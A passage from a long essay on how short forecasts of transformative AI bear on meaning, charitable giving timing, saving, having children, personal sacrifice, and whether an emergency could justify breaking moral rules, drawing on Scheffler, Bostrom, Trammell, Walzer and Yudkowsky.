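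Wolf's argument is persuasive for acts that are complete in themselves, such as comforting someone, but weaker for cancer research, whose value depends on how many future patients there will be.

Scheffler says he would rather die early and have humanity continue than live longer as the last person on Earth, but that might only show that he would hate to be alone. To test how much people care about humanity's survival for its own sake, Niko Kolodny suggested a choice between dying early while humanity continues and living to old age but having humanity perish when you do. Nobody has to live alone in either case, so anyone who would still choose to die early cares about more than having company. We can't infer from that choice, though, whether their kindnesses or promises would lose their point if humanity were about to end.

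Scheffler's cases differ in an important way from a near horizon because the end in his cases is certain. Suppose a historian's book would lose 60% of its value if humanity died out soon after publication. With a 20% chance of extinction, the book's expected value is still 88% of the full amount (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4). People facing such odds may also be able to improve them, which Scheffler counts as good fortune. If what we care about now depends on humanity having a future, we have a reason to protect that future even if we give no weight to the happiness of people not yet born.

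### If nobody needs help

Ordinary good acts could become unnecessary if people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines such a future, in which people live in a "post-instrumental" condition where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that this goes much further than the loss of jobs. Tiny machines could keep people fit while they slept, and AI could edit new knowledge directly into their brains, so they would have no practical reason to exercise or study.

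In such a world, pulling a child out of a pond may change nothing, because a machine would have done it a moment later. The rescue then has almost no moral weight, even though the child's life matters as much as ever.

Some philosophers would see this as a threat to the meaning of life. Hammerton describes Thaddeus Metz's theory as requiring a meaningful life to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. He also thinks that lives with less meaning could make up for it in pleasure and beauty, and that AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these gains against the loss of meaning.

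Scheffler's discussion of games raises a further doubt about artificial purpose. Monopoly players care where they put a hotel, even though they know it doesn't really matter. Scheffler suspects that this is a relief because so much else in life does matter. If he is right, challenges designed by AI might lose their appeal once people no longer had serious work to escape from.

It would be perverse to keep others in need so that someone could help them, even if people might miss being needed. A doctor whose patients no longer get malaria may have to find a new purpose, but the patients are better off. Some acts can't be passed to a machine, because their value depends on who performs them. A machine might write a better apology, but the injured person wants one from whoever did the harm. The same is true of going to a friend's funeral or keeping a promise to be there in person.

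Bostrom's condition also requires much more than safety. A civilisation could reduce existential risk to a very low level in 2032 and still contain hundreds of millions of poor people. Mousa notes that explosive growth could make it technically possible to end poverty quickly, but would not guarantee the poor a share. Until they received one, feeding someone would be as useful as it is today.

### The wrongs a safe civilisation could commit

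Calling the world solved also assumes that people have correctly identified its problems. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog worries more about terrible things that a surviving civilisation might do than about extinction. The post draws on the philosopher Evan Williams, who challenges readers to name any society but our own that did not practise systematic oppression, fight unnecessary wars or torture people. Past societies mostly failed to see their own wrongs, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to have none.

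Factory farming is the blogger's clearest modern example, but wild animal suffering may be a greater worry for the future. Most wild animals live short lives that end in starvation, disease or predation, and most people want to preserve nature as it is. People who would gladly give up factory farms might therefore spread this suffering to other planets without noticing that anything was wrong. They might also create vast numbers of digital minds and mistreat them because nobody had worked out whether they could feel.

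Such wrongs could continue after their original purpose is gone. Vaintrob and West point out that American law requires the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. If AI systems enforced a law like that indefinitely, farms could go on raising animals that nobody wanted to eat.

Better technology will prevent some of these errors. If meat grown from cells is cheaper than chicken, people can stop eating chickens without becoming more virtuous. Better advice may also help, but Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would take it. Many already think they should give up meat or give more to charity, but don't. The blogger can't imagine world leaders agreeing to fill the universe with happy digital minds just because an AI adviser recommended it.

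That last example also shows how hard it is to say what counts as an error. On many theories, creating more happy beings is good, so a civilisation that didn't do so would waste most of what it could achieve, but on others, leaving a galaxy empty wrongs nobody. Because the best possible world according to one theory might be terrible according to another, good intentions aren't enough to make a safe future a good one.

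This is why Ord wants a secure humanity to undertake a long reflection. The central idea is to put off irreversible decisions, such as how to divide the stars, until people understand much better what is at stake. Other decisions would not have to wait, and most people could carry on with ordinary life while anyone who wished took part in the argument.

The delay could sacrifice little. If civilisation can last a billion years, a thousand years of reflection would take up a millionth of that time. If the reflection made all the remaining years 1% more valuable, the gain would be about 10,000 times the loss. If civilisation can expect only 50,000 years, a thousand years of reflection would take up 2% of them, and would have to make the rest about 2% more valuable to be worthwhile. Both calculations overstate the loss because they count the years of reflection as worthless, when people could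 be living good lives in them.

Making everyone wait would be harder. A country or company that expected to gain from settling space first would have a strong reason to go ahead, and a power able to stop it might also be able to impose its own values permanently. The beings with the most to lose might have no say, since wild animals can't argue their case and digital minds may not be allowed to. People might also agree on something false after centuries of reflection.

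Even so, people who notice a wrong that everyone else accepts would have important work to do in a secure civilisation. If survival leaves most of the future's value undecided, persuading others to correct such a wrong before it becomes permanent could matter as much as anything done before the horizon. AI might do the moral philosophy better than any person, but if people remain in charge and ignore its advice, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, someone will have to persuade them to act on it.

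## Should people bring forward their giving, work and personal plans?

Someone with $10,000 to give away can give it this year or invest it and give more later. The best-known arguments for waiting assume that people will still be able to use the money well a century or two from now. A horizon only years away undermines that assumption.

### The case for waiting

MacAskill calculates that a fund earning 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. The rest of the economy grows too, but if its returns beat economic growth by one percentage point a year, the fund's share of the world economy still becomes seven times as large. For someone who thinks civilisation might last billions of years, a delay of two centuries matters very little in itself.

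The economist Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the growth models described earlier, has done the most to develop this idea, which he calls patient philanthropy. He explained it in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…*. Most people care less about what happens after they die, and this impatience keeps interest rates high. A hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as owning it outright, so anyone willing to wait a century can buy the land from then on for the remaining 10%.

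Such long-lived funds have existed before. Trammell mentions the waqfs, which were Islamic charitable trusts. As he recalled, they came to own roughly a tenth to a quarter of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire before governments or the First World War ended many of them. In 2021 a group of donors that included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put $1 million into a new Patient Philanthropy Fund. Its organisers hoped to raise $100 million, according to Inside Philanthropy (2021).

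Waiting also gives people time to learn. In one of MacAskill's examples, you have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for some money, and a later person would have an 80% chance. Passing the money on is the better choice, even if up to a quarter of it is lost before it reaches them.

The case for waiting is weaker for gifts to the very poor, because they are getting richer. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares the 5.2% annual return on shares over the past 125 years with the 2.62% annual income growth of the world's poorest tenth over the past 35. If a dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, a gift does about 2.5% more good for each year the donor waits. GiveWell sometimes assumes that the benefit falls faster as people get richer, which reduces the gain from waiting to about 1% a year. A reader added that other donors may pay for the best projects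 in the meantime.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that the poor could do the investing themselves. If donors gave them $10 billion today and they put it all into shares returning 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. If they would rather spend it now, that is some evidence that they need it now. Trammell could reply that the people who would benefit in 2126 have no say in that decision.

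### When the horizon is close

Interest helps only if the money can still do good at the end of the wait. Suppose a donor waits T years at a yearly return of r, and p is the chance that a dollar will then do as much good as it does now. With p the only other consideration, waiting is better if

p × (1 + r)ᵀ > 1

| Years of waiting | Growth at 5% | Lowest p that justifies waiting at 5% | Lowest p at 7% |
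|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 95% | 93% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 78% | 71% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 61% | 51% |
| 20 | 2.65 | 38% | 26% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 9% | 3% |
| 200 | about 17,000 | 0.006% | 0.0001% |

Over two centuries, invested money grows so much that waiting beats giving now at almost any chance that the money can still matter. Over ten years it grows only 1.63-fold, so waiting is worse unless that chance is above 61%.

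For a donor who wants to reduce existential risk, money loses nearly all its use at the horizon, whichever way things turn out. If we treat the arrival of transformative AI as the horizon, *Broad Timelines* makes the choice between giving now and investing to give later a close one. Ord gives an 80% chance that AI takes longer than five years, just above the 78% needed to justify a five-year wait. But he gives only about a 50% chance that it takes longer than twelve years, and a twelve-year wait needs 56%. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated within five years, so a donor who accepts his forecast would have to earn about 15% a year to break even by waiting that long. A donor who accepts Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year would need a 50% return in that year.

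Asked in 2020 about people who expected AI to transform the world within a decade, Trammell agreed that they had "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". If that transformation was further off, he thought it unclear whether they should spend or wait.

Several things shift the break-even point. If learning during the ten years raises the chance of a good decision from 60% to 80%, as in MacAskill's example, the required p falls from 61% to 46%. If money spent after the horizon still does 30% as much good, for example by improving how a safe civilisation governs itself, the required p falls to about 45%. Being able to change plans also matters, because a donor who intends to wait ten years but starts spending when AI seems two years away loses much less than one whose money is in a trust that can't pay out.

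Last-minute spending can only achieve so much, though, because good researchers take years to train and an organisation can't usually multiply its staff by ten in a few months. Waiting is therefore most attractive for money that can be used quickly, such as grants to existing teams, and least attractive for anything that has to be built from nothing.

### Money in AI shares

Much of the money that might go to reducing AI risk comes from the AI industry. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Donors who hold AI shares have a reason to wait that other donors lack. Their shares may rise enormously if AI is about to transform the economy, just when money for safety is most urgently needed. If AI develops slowly, the shares may fall, but there will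 be more time to raise money elsewhere.

This protection proved unreliable in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. In November, forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier, while investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. After a 25% loss, a fund growing 5% a year needs almost six years to recover. A donor with most of their wealth in one industry therefore has a reason to sell some shares soon, whatever they believe about AI, and can decide separately when to give the money away.

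### How fast should a large fund spend?

The break-even calculation works for a small donor, whose gift hardly changes what the next dollar can achieve. A fund that pays for much of a field has to spread its spending over time, because the first million dollars in a year does more good than the hundredth million. Under Trammell's rule, the best plan for such a fund is to spend a fraction δ of its money each year, where δ is the yearly chance that the fund becomes useless through extinction, theft or a drift away from its founders' values. The rule assumes that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, and it applies at a typical time in history.

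With a δ of 1%, the fund should spend 1% a year. The interest rate doesn't change this, because a higher rate makes the fund larger later but also makes each later dollar less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A near horizon raises δ. Ord's one in five chance of AI within five years implies about 4.5% a year, Greenblatt's even chance implies about 14%, and Christiano's one in three chance within a single year implies about 40%. Under the rule, it is never best to spend everything at once, because the rule assumes that a year with no spending would be disastrous. The rule also covers only the danger that the money becomes useless. Trammell notes that a 1% yearly risk of extinction that nobody could reduce would raise the spending rate by just one percentage point. People feel more urgency than that because they think they can reduce the risk, which is a separate reason to spend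 early.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model that includes this second reason. A single funder starts with $4 billion set aside for AI risk. The money grows by 20% a year at first, as new donors join, and later by 8.5%. Each year the funder divides its spending between research, which makes AI safer if developers use it, and influence over those developers. Both have steeply diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more new research, and doubling it on influence produces only 15% more new influence. Influence also loses half its value in just under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

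Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as preparation improves. The funder chooses its spending to maximise

sum over dates of (chance that AGI arrives then) × (chance of success if it does) × (a discount of 2% a year for other disasters)

The next table gives the average share of the fund that Cook and Corlouer found it best to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

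| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The harder the problem is, the faster funders should spend if AGI is close, and the slower they should spend if it is far away. Returns to preparation follow an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing on a hard problem. A funder with decades ahead does better to save until it can afford enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with eight years can't wait that long.

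Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% of their money a year on AI risk. In the medium case, the best plan beat a steady 4% a year by 39% if the median was 2030, but by only 12% if it was 2050. Starting with ten times as much money only roughly doubled the chance of success, from 32% to 67%. This weakens the case for saving, because a fund that grows by 50% while its owners wait raises the chance of success by much less than 50%.

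The model's results depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about some of them for only five minutes. When he ran the model with a range of values for most inputs instead of single guesses, the best constant spending rate fell to 4–6% a year. The best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The model also leaves out safety research that others would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so a funder who thinks money could help bring about a pause should probably spend faster than the table's rates.

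*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model and reaches a more cautious answer, with a best spending rate at or below 5% a year even if AGI comes soon. In both models, a closer date calls for faster spending, but for a very close date the best rate in one is several times the rate in the other. Neither is a good guide for late 2026, when several forecasters expect AI that outperforms every human researcher within about a year. Even Cook and Corlouer's earliest case put the median date eight years ahead.

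One of their inputs illustrates a danger of waiting to give, which is that the money can be lost in the meantime. In October 2022, they published an estimate that people in the effective altruism community had about $32 billion to give. More than half of this was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks later.

### What funders have done

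Large funders have moved some giving forward, though often for reasons other than existential risk. Bill Gates announced in May 2025 that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over twenty years and close in 2045, decades earlier than planned. If it spends evenly, three quarters of that money will still be unspent in 2030. That will hardly matter if transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, but spending at that pace would be a serious misjudgement if transformative AI arrived in 2028 and left little for the foundation to do.

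Coefficient Giving's increased 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations fits the argument better. If it is right that more money will be available for such work later, each dollar given then will do less good, which is a reason to give now even if AI comes slowly.

There is also a wider campaign, unrelated to AI, to get rich people to give sooner. Bridgespan (2026), an adviser to charities, reviewed such efforts among major American donors and acknowledged that readers might disagree about whether philanthropy is slow. The richest 0.1% of Americans now hold more wealth than the GDP of any country except the United States and China, so even a small change in when they give would affect a lot of money.

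Donors who expect different dates can partly compensate for one another. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the impatient donors fund everything early on and the patient ones fund everything later. A donor who expects the horizon in 2029 behaves like an impatient donor compared with one who expects it in 2060. If most of the money for AI safety belongs to people who expect an early date, someone who expects a late one may do more good by saving, and vice versa. Forethought also matches particular projects to early and late dates.

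Ordinary donors often give a fixed share of their income each year, a schedule Trammell thinks is almost certainly wrong. If charities are spending too slowly, donors should give more now and less later, and if charities are spending too fast, donors should save. Someone who had planned to give 10% of their income for ten years might instead give 20% for five. If AI arrives after five years, they will have given twice as much by then. If it doesn't, they will have given half of the money five years early and missed out on the 28% it would have earned, a fairly small loss. But they may also have run down their savings and be unable to give if a better opportunity comes in 2033.

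### Which work should come first?

Ord's 2014 essay *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* describes why an hour of work may be worth more early or late. The reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it addresses the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway.

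Other kinds of work are worth more the earlier people do them. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. Someone who learns a skill early has longer to use it. Work that attracts other people can multiply, and Ord thought an early hour of it might produce a hundred hours later. Some research has to happen in sequence, so it can't all wait until the final year.

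Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work, followed by more research on particular dangers. He based this on surveys in which AI experts gave a median date of 2040 or 2050 for roughly human-level AI.

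That decade ended in 2024. By Ord's original timetable, people should already have been shifting towards direct work, and the forecasts of 2026 strengthen the case. Nearsightedness matters less now that researchers can test the kinds of AI system they are worried about. Recruiting a student who will need six years to become useful also makes little sense if AI arrives in three. But if AI takes until 2045, a field that has stopped recruiting and training people will have given up the growth that Ord valued highly. The degree and the book discussed earlier show how these considerations can tip a decision either way.

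Even in 2014 there was an argument for doing some direct work early, which Ord credits to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Like Greenblatt's case for short timelines, it rests on the point that if a danger arrives early, few people will have worked on it. Early research was therefore valuable as insurance, even if the danger was unlikely to arrive early.

### Do people save less when they expect the end?

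During the Cold War, many people had reason to doubt they would live to spend their savings. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not. By 1989 that share had fallen to 29%. If war would make savings worthless, a dollar invested for ten years at 5% a year, with a 50% chance of war in that time, has an expected value of 81 cents.

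In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) tested whether this fear reduced saving in the United States. He took a standard statistical model of saving and added measures of how threatening nuclear war seemed, including the amount of press coverage it received and the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* use to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe. Americans saved substantially less when the threat seemed greater, though Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive. National saving changes for many other reasons, and the clock reflects the opinions of a few editors rather than the public's.

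Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after adjustment for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Some unmeasured trait could still make people both expect war and save less. But *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?* (Russett and colleagues, 1994) found the same relationship over time, using public opinion about war across much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

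People who saved less because they feared a war may have judged the risk correctly, but the war did not happen. At 5% a year, $1,000 they chose not to invest in 1983 would have grown to about $7,000 by 2023.

The Cold War surveys measured a vague fear of war. Ned Augenblick, Jesse Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The Economics of Faith*, studied followers of Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster who had announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. Shortly before then, the researchers offered them either $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, payable after that date. Most took the $5. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but don't set a date, were willing to wait for much smaller amounts.

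Someone who prefers $5 now to $500 in four weeks must be about 99% sure that the later money will be useless to them. The experiment suggests that Camping's followers were acting on a sincere belief, though a false one, and were not simply repeating what their group said. Few people who worry about AI are anywhere near this certain, so their beliefs are consistent with much smaller changes in behaviour. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction within five years should value $500 payable in five years at up to $400, before allowing for interest, and should turn down an offer of $5 now instead.

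Financial markets put a price on such beliefs. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish first set out the argument in 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be much richer soon. If many investors held either belief, they would save less or borrow more, and interest rates would rise. A common formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate above inflation, is

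real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + θ × expected growth of consumption

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If investors came to believe in a 20% risk of extinction over the next five years, real rates should rise by about 4.5 percentage points. If they expected consumption to grow by 10% a year instead of 2%, rates should rise by about 8 points with θ at 1. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish showed that real rates do tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. They concluded that the low long-term rates of the time meant markets were not expecting transformative AI soon, whether safe or not.

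One reply is that markets may be wrong. Investors who expect extinction can't collect on a bet that pays afterwards, so they have less reason than usual to correct the price. They can profit only if others adopt their view before then. The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. A worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and eliminate their job has a reason to save more, which would push rates down.

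Whether a donor should give sooner depends mainly on how their own forecast differs from the market's. If everyone came to expect AI soon, interest rates would rise and partly make up for the risk of waiting. At 10% a year, waiting ten years is worthwhile if there is at least a 39% chance that the money can still matter. But for someone who expects AI much sooner than other investors do, market interest rates are too low to justify waiting.

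### Pensions and children

The same calculation applies to private saving, but the time horizon affects a pension differently from a charitable fund. If existential risk became very low, a safety donor would have almost nothing left to fund, but a retired person would still need money to live on. Savings become useless only if their owner dies before spending them, or if AI makes everyone so rich that they don't need them.

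A dollar invested for 30 years at 5% grows to $4.32, so in expectation it buys more than a dollar spent now if the chance of needing it is above 23%. If an employer matches the contribution, the threshold drops to about 12%. Someone who is 50% confident that AI will make their pension irrelevant should therefore usually keep paying into it, unless they would get much more from the money today.

Wrongly giving up on saving would also do more harm than saving for a retirement that never comes. Suppose a 35-year-old had planned to save $10,000 a year until 65, but skips the first ten years because they expect the world to end or be transformed. If neither happens, they will retire with about $330,000 instead of $664,000, because the first third of the contributions would have provided half of the pension. If they keep saving and humanity dies out after five years, they have gone without $50,000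 worth of other things, a real but much smaller loss. In an intermediate outcome, AI has taken their job and the gains have gone mainly to people who own shares, which would make savings more valuable than ever.

People who expect big changes can still choose a savings account they can draw on at any time over one that pays out only in old age, and keep enough cash to live through a long spell without work. These choices cost a little in tax or interest if AI comes late.

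The decision to have children is harder to quantify. Some people who expect advanced AI within a decade have decided not to have a family, because they think the child would probably die young or because they can't imagine what they would be preparing the child for. Others want to wait until the outcome is clear. On the figures used throughout, with a 20% risk of extinction in the next five years and very little afterwards, a child born now has about an 80% chance of surviving the danger. For most of history, about half of all children died before fifteen, and people still had families. Someone who puts the risk well above 50% is in a different position, though even then it isn't obvious that a short and happy life would be worse for the child than never having been born.

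Delaying plans is the riskiest choice if the predicted dates are wrong. A woman who postpones having children from 32 to 42 because she expects existential risk to be settled by then may find that little has changed and that she can no longer have them. Freezing her eggs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If AI brings the medicine that optimists hope for, waiting may do no harm, because people could have children at any age. But a couple who wait for that medicine are relying on AI to arrive, be safe and solve age-related infertility before it is too late for them.

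## What may a short window ask of one person?

A few years can decide humanity's future while most people alive have no way to affect the result. A closer horizon gives MacAskill's farmer in the Central African Republic no more influence over the decisions. MacAskill concludes that anyone with resources to spend should ask who could use them best, as well as when. A nurse convinced that existential risk will end by 2031 still has to work out what a nurse can do about it, and the best answer may be to give some money to someone better placed.

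### What one more person adds

Suppose that 10,000 people work on reducing the risk of extinction until the horizon, and together they lower it by five percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, they save 400 million present lives in expectation, an average of 40,000 each. But someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much difference one more person would make, rather than this average.

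If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the workforce adds about the same benefit. The number of lives that the first n people save in expectation is then

400 million × ln(1 + n) / ln(10,001)

| Order of joining | Present lives this person adds in expectation |
|---|---|
| 100th | 430,000 |
| 1,000th | 43,000 |
| 10,000th | 4,300 |
| 100,000th | 430 |

The last of the 10,000 adds about a ninth of the average.

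Some work achieves little unless enough people do it. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that closing one coal plant leaves the world a little cooler, whereas shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity but only delay everyone's death slightly. On this view, only a worldwide ban on building superintelligence would help. One campaigner's work could still be worth a lot, because nobody knows how many campaigners a ban would take. Suppose a ban would cut the risk by ten percentage points, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything up to 20,000. Then 10,000 campaigners have an even chance of success, and each adds a 1 in 20,000 chance, which is worth 40,000 lives, the same as the average. But if a ban certainly needs 15,000 campaigners, the 10,000th adds nothing unless 5,000 more follow.

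In the logarithmic case, the newcomer may take a post that someone else would have filled. If the next applicant would have done the job 80% as well, and has nothing else useful to do, hiring the newcomer adds only a fifth of the 4,300 lives, or 860. If the rejected applicant does good work elsewhere in the field, hiring the newcomer still adds most of the 4,300. Replaceability therefore matters most in a field that has more good applicants than money to pay them.

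The newcomer might also make things worse. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that promoting AI safety has sped up AI development and that controlling computing power would lead to authoritarian rule. If the newcomer's work has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing as much harm, the expected gain falls from 860 lives to about 340.

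That is still a lot of good. At 40 years of life each, by Tarsney's benchmark it does about as much good as giving $4.5 million in cash to people in extreme poverty. But it is less than a hundredth of the average.

### Must they give up everything else?

The demandingness objection holds that a moral theory can't be right if it requires too much of people. It usually concerns sacrifices for others alive today, such as giving much of one's savings to the poor. *High risk, low reward* describes a stronger version, against the claim that we must spend our wealth on the vast number of people still to come. Many readers may find this claim even less plausible, because it also means neglecting present poverty and racial injustice.

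Thorstad thinks high existential risk brings back the ordinary version of the problem. If the risk stays high, reducing it this century does only modest good, and savings meant for future people may never reach them. Someone who judges acts by their results may then do more good by helping people alive today.

That argument fails if the danger ends in five years, because reducing the risk before then is enormously valuable again. But many of the people this would save are already alive, so the complaint about neglecting present people is much weaker, although the complaint about sacrifice remains.

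Suppose the newcomer's job takes 10,000 hours, or 40 hours a week for five years. At 340 lives in expectation, that is about 29 hours of work per life. Someone who wrongly used the average of 40,000 lives would think each hour off meant four fewer lives saved, and could hardly justify any rest. Saving a life with 29 hours of work is still an extraordinary return, but people have long faced demands of roughly this size. If a good health charity can save a year of life for $100, a donor who takes home $40 an hour can pay for 40 years of life with 100 hours' wages. For this newcomer, the short window makes that familiar demand three to four times as strong.

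*The Tyranny of Existential Risk* argues that rejecting utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the most wellbeing they can, won't remove the demand, because even a commonsense morality on which it is good to save lives requires immense care for the far future. But an act can be good without being required, and most people's morality leaves them room for a family and projects of their own once they have done a fair amount for others. The principle that Greaves and colleagues proposed requires the better act only where the extra sacrifice is comparatively small, so someone who accepts it might have to change jobs but wouldn't have to give up their children.

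A short window limits how long the sacrifice lasts, and three hard years are easier to ask of someone than forty. According to the post, heroism feels noble in the moment, but much less so to someone young and healthy who must devote a whole life to one cause. But forecasts change, and someone who believes every year that the window will close in three more years will keep making sacrifices until they retire.

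The usual practical defence of a normal life is that people who neglect sleep and friendship soon stop being useful. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* objects that this defence fails as timelines shorten, because rest has less time to make up for the work it displaces. Whether it fails depends on how sure people are about when the window will close. Suppose someone who works to exhaustion does one and a half times the normal amount for two years, then burns out and does half the normal amount from then on. The next table shows the total work done, measured in years of work at the normal rate.

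| Horizon arrives after | Working to exhaustion | Steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 | 2 |
| 4 years | 4 | 4 |
| 6 years | 5 | 6 |
| 12 years | 8 | 12 |

The post is right if the horizon is certainly two years away. But if the alternative is twelve years, working to exhaustion is better only for someone more than 80% sure of the two-year date. If work in the first two years counts three times as much as later work, the threshold falls to 40%. Few forecasters are 80% sure of such an early date, though some may be 40% sure. Someone who has saved some energy can also work harder if the date becomes clearer, and tired people make mistakes that matter more in dangerous work.

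None of this addresses the post's other complaint, that it would be bleak to value friends and sleep only because they keep us productive.

### Does an emergency suspend the rules?

People who would never lie or steal for their own benefit may think it acceptable to do so to save the world. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) gives a well-known account of when an emergency might permit what morality normally forbids. He borrows the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and sets two conditions. The danger must be imminent, and it must be of a horrifying kind, as a Nazi victory in Europe would have been. Even then, leaders may override the rights of innocent people only if they have no other reasonable chance of escaping the danger. They must have looked hard for alternatives, and their fear must be neither hysterical nor self-serving.

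Churchill used the phrase early in the Second World War, when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters and cut off Germany's iron ore supply. Walzer thinks this was much too soon. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the British were hoping for a quick victory, not trying to avoid defeat.

After France fell in 1940, the danger to Britain was real and close. Bombers were its only means of attacking Germany, but only a third of the crews who reached their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of them. Walzer thinks Britain could then justify bombing cities, though doing so was still a crime against the people it killed. By the summer of 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States had given Britain other ways to win. The bombing continued, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed.

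Human extinction is terrible enough to meet Walzer's second condition, and a 20% risk within five years might meet the first. But people who want to reduce the risk can still publish research, campaign, strike, sue and press governments for a treaty, so they would struggle to claim that they have run out of lawful options.

Walzer also reserves the exception for leaders acting on behalf of a whole political community. A private person may fight off an attacker but may not kill a bystander, even to stay alive. He admits he isn't sure he can explain this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* objects that a mother struggling to keep her children alive in a refugee camp could claim necessity just as plausibly as a state. Accepting her claim would extend the exception to a great many people. Walzer instead became stricter. In 1973 he would let a well-meaning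 politician bribe a ward boss to win an election, but by 2004 he allowed such wrongs only if the community's survival was at stake.

A similar dispute concerns preventive war, in which a country attacks before its enemy has any realistic plan to attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war accepts that such an attack could in principle be a last resort. But it recommends that international law keep its restrictions, because people nearly always overestimate how well force will work and overlook its side effects.

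Desperation also doesn't make a wrong act effective. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that attacks on AI companies would not prevent superintelligence, because other people would continue the work elsewhere. Killing puppies won't cure a child's cancer, however sure the parents are that the child has it. Yudkowsky wants an international ban that governments enforce, if necessary by destroying an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. Such force is predictable, and anyone can avoid it by obeying the law. Opponents may still think the ban too dangerous to enforce, but it is different from private violence.

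### Rules for people who misjudge

Yudkowsky's reply covers wrongs that wouldn't work. Some lies and frauds would work, at least for a while, so they need a different answer.

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) appeals only to consequences to defend a rule against cheating your way into power. People evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If cheating your way into power seems good for everyone, that is weak evidence that it is, because it would probably seem so either way. People therefore do better to follow the rule, even in cases that look like exceptions.

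Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose that in 1,000 situations where someone is tempted to break a serious rule, breaking it would prevent a disaster in ten. People recognise nine of those ten, but they also mistakenly see an emergency in 99 of the other 990. Of the 108 people who feel sure they must break the rule, only nine are right. Breaking it in all 108 cases does good on balance only if each correct decision does more than 11 times as much good as each mistaken one does harm.

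When the stakes are human extinction, a small lie might pass that test, because a large enough benefit can outweigh almost any rate of error. This is the weak point of the argument. The argument is much stronger when a mistake could raise the risk of extinction. Someone who secretly takes control of an AI project to make it safer may do as much harm if they are wrong as good if they are right, and on these numbers they would usually be wrong.

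A lie can also defeat its own purpose. Suppose a researcher exaggerates a test result to win support for a pause in AI development. If nobody finds out, the chance of a pause rises from 30% to 35%, but if somebody does, it drops to 15%. If the chance of exposure is above 25%, the lie makes a pause less likely overall.

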